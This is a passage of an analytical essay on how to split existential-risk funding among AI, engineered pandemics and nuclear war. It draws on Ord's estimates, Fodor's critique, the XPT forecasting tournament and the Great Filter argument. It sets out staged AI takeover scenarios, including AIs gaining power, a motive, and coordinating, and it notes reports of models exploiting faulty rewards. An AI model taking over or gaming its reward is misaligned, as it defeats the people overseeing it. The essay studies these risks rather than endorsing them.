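Ord's figures are 0.1 for AI, 0.0333 for engineered pandemics and 0.001 for nuclear war. Dividing each by their total, 0.1343, gives about 74% for AI, 25% for pandemics and 0.7% for nuclear war. A donor who split $100 million in these proportions would spend about $740,000 on nuclear war. AI would get three times as much as pandemics, whereas Coefficient Giving gave it five or six times as much in 2024 and 2025.

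The formula eventually fails, because enough doublings would make the danger negative. In a more realistic version, each doubling removes a fraction of the remaining danger. If that fraction is a tenth and all three dangers start with equal budgets, the shares become 71%, 27% and just over 1%, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters.

Differences in tractability, meaning how much a doubling of funding achieves, matter more. If f varies between risks, each risk's share is proportional to f × p. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the money removes 2% of the danger from AI, 4% from pandemics and 10% from nuclear war. The shares would then be 58%, 39% and 3%. Nuclear work would get four times as much as before, but its share would still be small because nuclear war, though five times as tractable as AI, is a hundred times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

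Existing spending can change a donor's shares even more, because the rule applies to everyone's money combined. Suppose other people already spend $10 million on AI, $40 million on pandemics and $30 million on nuclear war, and a new donor has $120 million. The rule would give nuclear war only $1.5 million of the combined $200 million, so the donor should add nothing to the $30 million it already has. The other $170 million should be split three to one, with $127.5 million for AI and $42.5 million for pandemics. Since others already cover part of those amounts, the donor should give $117.5 million to AI and $2.5 million to pandemics. A donor who agrees with Ord that pandemics deserve a quarter of all spending on these risks would therefore give them only about 2% of their own money.

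Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that a high total risk may not strengthen the case for spending on existential risk as a whole. In the simplest version of the model, every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Halving this century's risk is worth half of v, whether r is 20% or 2%. A higher r gives us more risk to remove, but it also makes a later catastrophe more likely to cut short the future we have saved. If r is 1 in 6, halving only the AI part of this century's risk would be worth 0.3v, or about thirty years of human existence at today's value.

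This doesn't alter the shares, because the shorter expected future reduces the value of work on every danger equally. It does affect how much money should go to existential risk rather than, say, global poverty. Surviving this century would be worth far more if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, as Ord hopes. Thorstad thinks such a fall is unlikely.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

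A government that raises taxes to prevent disasters faces a different problem from a donor with a fixed sum. The usual test is to fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that this test can fail when the projects are large.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. They measure welfare as −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so each further loss hurts more as people get poorer.

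| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the test on its own, since people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and they feel the second payment more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, so after giving up 40% for the first, they would give up only a third of what they have left for the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

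Martin and Pindyck sum this up by saying that benefits add but costs multiply. If B is the proportional gain in welfare from preventing a catastrophe, and K the proportional loss from paying for it, then a society that is going to prevent the first catastrophe should prevent the second only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

In the example, the left side is 1.24 and the right side is 1.67. The more valuable the first project, the harder it is for the second to qualify. Preventing catastrophes in order of severity can also be a mistake, because sometimes the best plan is to leave the worst one alone and prevent two others. The same problem arises with many small projects as with a few large ones. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should carry out about 17 of them and then stop, however many remain.

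They applied the method to seven real dangers, including a very deadly virus, climate change and nuclear terrorism. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces the result that the set of catastrophes worth preventing depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are. People who agreed on every probability could therefore still disagree about how to spend the budget.

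The result is less relevant to existential-risk philanthropy, which costs far too little to make the world noticeably poorer. The model also concerns lost consumption rather than extinction. In both cases, the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the others, but in opposite directions. In the model, other catastrophes make each one more worth preventing, because people value what they have left more highly when the world is poorer. Other extinction risks make each one less worth preventing, because something else might destroy us anyway. If AI were the only danger, eliminating Ord's 10% risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century with its prospects intact by 10 percentage points. With the other risks in his table, it would raise that chance by only about 9 points.

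### Fodor's much lower estimates

The proportional rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and Ord didn't explain how he got his particular numbers from the mechanisms. James Fodor made this objection in a 2020 critique. He broke each danger into stages, estimated the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and multiplied. For AI this gave 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave different estimates for the same stages.

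| Stage | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Within a century, AI outperforms people at essentially everything | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to take over | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% |
| The result is extinction or permanent domination | 10% | 99% |
| All four | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Fodor's first number is the same as Ord's, so they disagree about what such an AI would do. Fodor argued that Hitler and Stalin rose to power through oratory, scheming and other people's loyalty, and that a machine without a body would struggle to inspire such loyalty. Shah answered that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as everyone did during the pandemic. AI might also become better than people at whatever it takes to gain power.

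Fodor objected that Ord had assumed a machine motivated to maximise a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. Shah accepted this as a criticism of Ord's wording, but thought that researchers would build maximisers by default, because they design AI to pursue the objectives it is given. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, found that argument too abstract. Real training is nowhere near perfect maximisation, and Ngo compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. Ngo was more concerned that training could instil goals nobody had specified. The reports of models cheating to get higher scores give Shah's side some support, since a model evidently doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to exploit a faulty reward.

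The largest gap is at the last stage. Fodor thought that an AI in power might change its goals over time, so people might not be subjugated permanently. Shah saw no reason to expect the change to favour people, and this answer seems better. Fodor conceded that later goal changes wouldn't matter if everyone were already dead.

Shah also rejected the single-AI takeover in favour of a scenario where many AI systems coordinate, with a 10% chance that they have both the motive and the ability. This brings the total to about 8%, close to Ord's 10%. Dividing the danger into stages makes an estimate easier to criticise, but not necessarily more accurate, since the same method produced estimates of 0.05%, 1.2% and 8%.

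Fodor's pandemic estimate is lower still, at 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. It is the product of five probabilities: a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, a 10% chance that people could make it within a century, a 20% chance that someone makes and releases it, a 10% chance that governments fail to contain it, and a 10% chance that medicine fails too.

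The first number is low for good reasons. A pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave only 7,000 survivors, and even that many might be enough for humanity to recover. Ebola at its worst kills about 90% of those it infects, and the Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe without ending civilisation there. A pathogen's traits also tend to trade off against one another. For example, none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's flu through the air died of it. Anyone who wanted to be sure of killing everybody would have to test the pathogen on many people in different climates without anyone noticing.

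Other parts of the calculation are weaker. It covers only extinction, while Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Fodor also focused mostly on deliberate attacks, but a laboratory accident requires no motive. Ord considers it very plausible that COVID-19 began with such an accident, and reports that credible investigations are about evenly split. Fodor's confidence in medicine is supported by the speed of vaccine development during the pandemic, when companies produced several vaccines within a year and the previous record was ten years. But health agencies performed worse than Ord had expected, and Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic.

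Small errors also multiply across five stages. If Fodor's guesses were each three times too low, the answer would be 243 times too low, and the risk would be about 1 in 2,000, still far below Ord's figure. Ord hasn't supplied a chain of steps that leads to his 1 in 30, which has the least visible support of the three main estimates.

### Grilo's nuclear estimate

Vasco Grilo, who has published estimates of several extinction risks, puts the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, it would happen about once in 170 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 1.7 million times Grilo's. Grilo takes Ord's annual figure to be half that, which makes the ratio about 840,000. For supervolcanoes, the figure attributed to Ord is about 15 million times Grilo's.

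Grilo's explanation is that people who guess at extinction risks don't distinguish properly between small and extremely small probabilities, and that detailed modelling corrects this. That is probably true of many guesses. Ord agrees that no known mechanism leads from today's arsenals to extinction, so a model built from known mechanisms is bound to give a tiny number.

The model itself could be wrong. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that it omits something important, and that the annual risk in that case would be Ord's 1 in 100,000. The overall risk would then be at least 1 in 100 million a year, about 1,700 times Grilo's figure. Defending a risk of 10⁻¹² would require almost perfect certainty about how smoke, crops and desperate people would behave after a war unlike any in history. Grilo's number also excludes a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves some people alive,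 and it describes the near term, whereas Ord's estimate covers a century in which arsenals may grow.

The proportional rule gives very different budgets depending on whose figures go into it.

| Probabilities used | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord for all three | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Fodor for AI and pandemics, Ord for nuclear war | 33% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Fodor for AI and pandemics, Grilo for nuclear war | 99.6% | 0.4% | about 0.0001% |

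Lower estimates of AI risk don't necessarily mean less money for reducing it, because its share also depends on the other risks. Someone who accepts Fodor's doubts but keeps Ord's nuclear figure should spend twice as much on preventing nuclear war as on AI risk. If they accept both critics, they should spend almost everything on AI risk, even though they put it at only 1 in 2,000.

A donor who can't decide between Ord and the critics might average their estimates. The ordinary average again gives 74% to AI, 25% to pandemics and 1% to nuclear war, because the critics' numbers are so small that averaging halves each of Ord's. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use to combine probabilities of very different sizes, gives 96% to AI, almost 4% to pandemics and about 0.01% to nuclear war.

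## Judging by track record: the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's estimates and those of his critics differ by factors ranging from hundreds to millions, and donors have no agreed way to choose between them by weighing their arguments about mechanisms. Donors could instead give more weight to people who have forecast other things well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found such people through forecasting contests funded by the US government. The best of them, selected for unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, became known as superforecasters.

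From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together for the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains why there was reason to trust each group. The experts knew about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general, while the superforecasters had a record of accuracy, though only over periods of up to two years. If each group learned what the other knew, their forecasts should have moved closer together.

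An ordinary forecasting contest rewards people for being right, which doesn't work for human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had given slow feedback as one reason in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The institute therefore rewarded participants for writing explanations that persuaded others and for predicting other participants' forecasts, which it could check right away. On each long-term question, participants gave their own forecast and guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Closer guesses scored higher, a method called reciprocal scoring. Someone who put the risk from AI at 20% could still score well by correctly guessing that most superforecasters would put it below 1%.

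The tournament had four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated their forecasts and wrote a shared summary of the strongest arguments for high and low forecasts. The published figures are medians of the individual forecasts from the last stage, after participants had had a chance to revise them.

### What the two groups predicted

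The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the AI figures below. The figures for pathogens come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
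|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Participants answered the question about all causes separately, so the other rows needn't add up to it.

The first three expert figures come from different groups: 29 AI experts, 7 biorisk experts and 13 nuclear experts. The pathogen figure is the least reliable. The institute asked that question only in surveys before and after the tournament, because it worried that a written debate about how a pathogen could cause extinction might give someone dangerous ideas. Half of the 14 biorisk experts skipped the second survey.

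The experts were also not typical of their professions. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk, and people who already fear extinction are presumably more willing to spend months discussing it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated human extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

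The definition of extinction matters most for AI. Many participants who gave low numbers argued that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in deserts, jungles and remote islands. That is a sensible reason to doubt that fewer than 5,000 people would be left, but it doesn't address Ord's main worry, a permanent loss of control that might leave billions alive. Some of the gap between Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore exists because they were estimating different outcomes.

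The nuclear experts put the risk from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, over five times Ord's 0.1%. The difference in definitions makes this gap more puzzling, because Ord's figure also covers a permanent collapse with survivors. The participants disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

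Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large enough to close the whole gap between superforecasters and experts on AI.

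### Shares depend on ratios, totals on levels

Under the proportional rule, each danger's share of a budget equals its share of the combined probability. The experts' three figures add up to 4.55% and the superforecasters' to 0.464%.

| Probabilities used | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Ord | 74% | 25% | 1% |

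AI has the largest share in every row. Its share is larger under the superforecasters' estimates than under the experts', although the superforecasters think extinction from AI is eight times less likely. Dividing every probability by eight would not change the shares. The superforecasters' estimates for AI and nuclear war are both roughly an eighth of the experts', so both groups rate AI about five times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters were far more sceptical about pathogens, so AI and nuclear war have larger shares of their total.

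The size of the whole budget is a different matter. Suppose a donor could also buy malaria nets, and would switch to nets once an extra dollar reduced the risk of extinction by less than some amount λ. Setting the earlier formula for the reduction per extra dollar equal to λ, and solving for spending, gives

spending on a danger = f × p ÷ (λ × ln 2)

where p is the probability of extinction and f is the fraction of it that each doubling of spending removes. Spending on each danger is now proportional to its probability, and the total is proportional to their sum. If the experts' numbers justified spending $1 billion, the superforecasters' would justify about $102 million. AI would get about $660 million in the first case and $84 million in the second, despite its larger share.

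This calculation assumes that a saved future is worth the same to both groups. That assumption fails in Thorstad's simplest model, where every later century is as dangerous as this one. The experts' estimate of total risk is six times as high, so the future they would be saving is only about a sixth as long. The budgets would then differ by a factor of less than two, instead of ten.

The participants also divided three hypothetical resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest allocation in every case but one. The exception came in the survey after the tournament, when the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war than to AI. Perhaps they thought that nuclear war deserved more money overall but that AI had been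 more neglected so far.

Their answer also makes sense if they cared about disasters short of extinction. The institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the risk at 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Under the proportional rule, nuclear war gets a 58% share, AI 31% and pathogens 12%. The experts' figures of 8% for nuclear weapons, 12% for AI and 3% for pathogens still put AI first, with 52%. So on the tournament's figures, a donor who wants to prevent extinction should put AI first whichever group they trust, but one who wants to prevent global catastrophes and trusts the superforecasters should put nuclear war first.

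### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the payments for persuasion. The groups' estimates diverged on extinction from engineered pathogens, a question that the institute had kept out of the debate. By the second survey, the superforecasters had cut their estimate about tenfold, while the biorisk experts had raised theirs slightly.

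Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants looked for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this description. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

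Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he met many superforecasters who thought the latest progress was hype. His account appears in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Other participants complained of slow replies and hasty notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

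Better conversation probably wouldn't have helped much. The institute later brought together 22 people, half of them worried that AI was a grave danger and half sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

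But when the question covered the next thousand years and a somewhat wider set of bad outcomes, the worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. So they disagreed mostly about when the danger would come. Sceptics of this kind have reason to think that much AI safety work can wait, but not that it is pointless.

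### Scoring the short-term questions

The tournament also included questions about the near future, so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check who had been right. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes that AI later achieved. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH, which contains competition mathematics; MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, which contains questions about long passages of text. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

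| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They were also too optimistic about clean technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

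Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The AI results favour the experts' view of AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so anyone who had trusted the two groups equally on this subject should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would give about 65 to 1, but that would count much the same surprise four times, because all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected.

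Being right about the pace of progress doesn't make the experts right about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under that assumption, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters'.

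### From three years to 2100

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to find that the most accurate forecasters leaned towards one view of the long term.

Reciprocal scores do show a pattern. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. The superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

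A more basic problem with short-term questions is that they mostly reward predicting that things will go on as before, while extinction would break every trend. An algorithm that always predicts no change would be right about extinction every year until the year it happened.

Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be little evidence of which group was right. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction by AI until then, and the experts' figure implies a 97% chance. The ratio of the two is 1.03, so survival would move someone who began with equal trust in the two groups from 50% to just under 51% confidence in the superforecasters. Alexander made the same point without the arithmetic. A donor who wants to know which group is right about extinction therefore has to rely on intermediate events, such as how AI systems behave as they become more capable.

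Views about those intermediate events have begun to change. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the participants, and most kept their forecasts. The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. Both groups had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts on a scale that ranks technologies by that effect.

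The panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group about timing. Both dates may be too late. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

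The update does not include a new extinction forecast. But if superforecasters now assume such AI will exist by 2070, and still think it would carry a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, then 1% is a better guide to their current view than 0.38%. With the other two figures unchanged, AI's share under the proportional rule would rise from 82% to 92%.

### 200,000 years of survival

For natural dangers there is a much longer record. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk is μ in every year, then

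chance of surviving T years = (1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μT)

With μ at 1 in 14,000 and T at 200,000, the exponent is about −14.3 and the chance of surviving is less than one in a million. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. With μ at 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving is 10%, so the true risk is probably below that figure too. If the record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, about two million years, the same 10% standard lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000.

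At 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk from now to the end of the century would be less than 0.1%. The superforecasters, the less worried of the two groups, put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly four times this limit. The limit also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because they too could have caused extinction during the past 200,000 years. It supports spending little on asteroids and volcanoes, at least if the concern is extinction. It applies less well to natural pandemics, because air travel now spreads diseases faster than before and modern medicine fights them better.

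We can't set a similarly low limit on the risk from new technologies, because T is too small. It is zero for an AI more capable than humanity and 81 years for nuclear weapons. By the same 10% standard, surviving those 81 years shows only that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is probably below 2.8%, and a steady risk of 2.8% a year would give a 94% chance of extinction within a century. The reasons to think the risk is far lower come from studying the weapons and their effects.

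Only survivors can do this calculation, so they are bound to find that their species has survived. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues thought this observation selection effect was unlikely to change their limits much. People could have done the calculation when our species was young. If natural dangers were severe, most of those who ever did it would have belonged to young species, so a record as long as ours would still be surprising. The limits also agree with the extinction rate of other mammals, which we can observe whether or not a given species survived.

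### Failed predictions of doom

People have long predicted the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In 1910 some newspaper readers feared that gas in the tail of Halley's Comet would poison everyone. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. Their paper in *Science*, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, was named for the date on which the curve reached infinity. That date passed three weeks ago, when the world's population was a little over eight billion.

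Sceptics take this record as a reason to discount warnings about AI. The usual reply is that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. A living person is certain to find no correct predictions on the list, whether such predictions are usually nonsense or usually well founded. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the record is no evidence either way.

The reply holds for the proportion of failures but not for their number. If fifty warnings had each had a 10% chance of coming true, only about one world in 200 would have survived them all, and people looking back would typically have found a much shorter list of failed warnings. A long list is therefore some evidence that the warnings on it were weak, for the same reason that a long history is evidence of low natural risk.

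The track record is much weaker evidence about the next warning, which may have nothing in common with the others. Miller worked from the Book of Daniel, and his failure counts against that method of dating the future. Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10 over a century, so he thought a safe century was the most likely outcome. Such a forecast is much harder to refute than one with a date, which protects it from criticism but is also a weakness.

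Predictions of catastrophe also fail for different reasons. The comet's gas was far too thin to hurt anyone, so the fear was baseless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The worst never happened, largely because governments agreed to phase the gases out. Counting that as a false alarm would penalise a useful warning. The Cuban missile crisis is harder to classify, and the tournament's participants couldn't agree on how much such near misses should raise a forecast.

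Predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to check them whether or not they come true. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, and we can't excuse that mistake by saying that no one would have survived to record a correct prediction. Predictions of smaller harms from AI have a mixed record. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But researchers had long warned that a capable system would exploit flaws in whatever reward it was trained on, and developers now see their models do so.

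## Why an AI that spreads through space would not explain the silence

Humanity has never lived with machines more capable than people, but other civilisations, if there were any, might have done so long ago. In June 2026 the economist Ben Golub called AI doom the Great Filter. On this view, we see no other civilisations because AI destroyed them. Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, both objected.

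The objection dates back to 2010, when Hanson credited it to Katja Grace in *Beware Future Filters*. Grace had just finished an undergraduate thesis arguing, on separate grounds, that more of the filter lies ahead of us than people think. Misaligned AI is often caricatured as a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. If one had arisen elsewhere, Hanson wrote, "we'd see the paperclips out there".

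The Great Filter is supposed to explain why nothing, whether alive or a machine, has visibly spread through space. If an AI killed its makers and then settled the galaxy in their place, we would still need to explain why we can't see the AI.

Hanson ruled out two other dangers on the same grounds. Our descendants might develop values we would hate, but they could still colonise space. The other danger was fast-spreading "grey goo", microscopic machines that make copies of themselves from whatever they touch. The dangers left on his list included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian government that ends growth.

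Gregory Lewis found the idea in a parenthetical remark by Hanson and developed it in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012). "UFAI" means unfriendly AI, an older name for misaligned AI. A commenter on the post wrote that people at the Singularity Institute had always believed that such an AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. It makes the puzzle worse because an AI that destroys its civilisation and expands ought to be as easy to see as a civilisation that survives and expands, whereas a civilisation that destroys itself with nuclear weapons goes quiet.

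The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its staff are among those most worried about AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. So people can be extremely worried about AI without thinking it explains why we see no sign of aliens.

### How likely is an empty sky?

Suppose that N civilisations reached our stage early enough for us to see what became of them. (Verendel and Häggström used N for planets, but here it stands for civilisations.) Let q be the chance that any one of them produces an expanding AI. If their fates are independent, then

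probability of silence = (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is 0.1 and N is 100, the probability of silence is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The table gives the probability for other values of q and N.

| Chance of an expanding AI, per civilisation | 1 civilisation | 10 civilisations | 100 civilisations | 1,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
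| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

Since we see no sign of other civilisations, either q is tiny or N is small. Someone who thinks q is 10% should doubt that more than about 28 civilisations ever reached our stage in places where we could see the results, because the probability of silence would then be below 5%.

The formula can't show which of the two numbers is small. It also treats the outcomes for different civilisations as independent, which may be wrong. For example, if travel between the stars is impossible, q is zero for every civilisation, and silence is certain however many there were.

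A tiny q could have several causes. A civilisation produces an expanding AI only if it survives long enough to build a very capable AI, it loses control of that AI, and the AI is the kind that spreads. If any one of these is very unlikely, q is tiny. We can't tell from the silence alone whether every civilisation in the galaxy kept its AI under control or died in a nuclear war before building one.

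### Three conclusions that people run together

People have used the visibility argument to claim that AI that spreads through space isn't the filter, that a late filter is evidence against such AI arising, and that AI isn't dangerous. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two.

The Great Filter is whatever stops matter from becoming something that spreads visibly through space. Almost by definition, then, an AI that expands this way isn't the filter, provided we would notice the expansion.

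Lewis added that believing in a late filter is a reason to doubt that we will produce an expanding AI, and vice versa. If many civilisations reached our stage and something stopped them all, hardly any of them produced an expanding AI, so we probably won't either. If a civilisation like ours is quite likely to produce one, there can't have been many civilisations like ours, and the filter must be mostly behind us.

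An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose there are either no other civilisations at our stage or 1,000, and a civilisation's chance of producing an expanding AI is either 10% or 0.01%. Before looking at the sky, someone gives each of the four combinations a 25% probability.

| After seeing an empty sky | Chance per civilisation is 10% | Chance per civilisation is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
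| No other civilisations | 34% | 34% |
| 1,000 other civilisations | practically zero | 31% |

The empty sky almost rules out the combination of many civilisations and a high chance of expanding AI. This person would therefore have to give up the 10% figure if they later learned that the 1,000 civilisations had existed, or conclude that the civilisations never existed if they learned that the figure was right.

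In the example, the silence should also reduce fear of AI, because it lowers belief in the 10% figure from 50% to 34%. But the drop is this large only for someone who thought it quite likely that there were 1,000 other civilisations. Someone who began 95% sure that there were none would go from 50% to 49%.

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, which Lewis posted on his own website in 2015, keeps a concession from the original that gives an extreme case of this. In this hypothetical case, a planet has one chance in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. With only about 10²² stars in the observable universe, we would almost certainly be alone whether the risk from AI was 90% or zero, so the silence would be no evidence about that risk. Lewis nevertheless thought the silence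 was substantial evidence for attributing less of the total existential risk to AI. That is reasonable for people who start out expecting the universe to be full of civilisations, but not for those who expect it to be nearly empty.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, for example, makes the leap to claiming that AI isn't dangerous. It starts from the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place in the universe isn't special. Unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing much beyond our present scale, and the essay concludes that we should worry about that unknown limit rather than about AIs that seek endless resources. One reply was that the filter may be behind us, in which case we may be close to unique and the limit need not exist. The Copernican principle is a poor guide here because of the observation selection effect that Bostrom pointed out.

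Even if civilisations are common, the silence is little comfort. It is equally strong evidence against civilisations that kept control of their AI and expanded with its help, because they would be visible too. If 1,000 civilisations reached our stage and none expanded in any form, then expansion by misaligned AI is very unlikely, but so is expansion with AI under control, which most people would prefer. Another commenter on Lewis's original post pointed out that a late filter not explained by AI implies some unidentified danger ahead that is much more likely than an AI catastrophe. AI would then look less dangerous mainly because something else would destroy us first.

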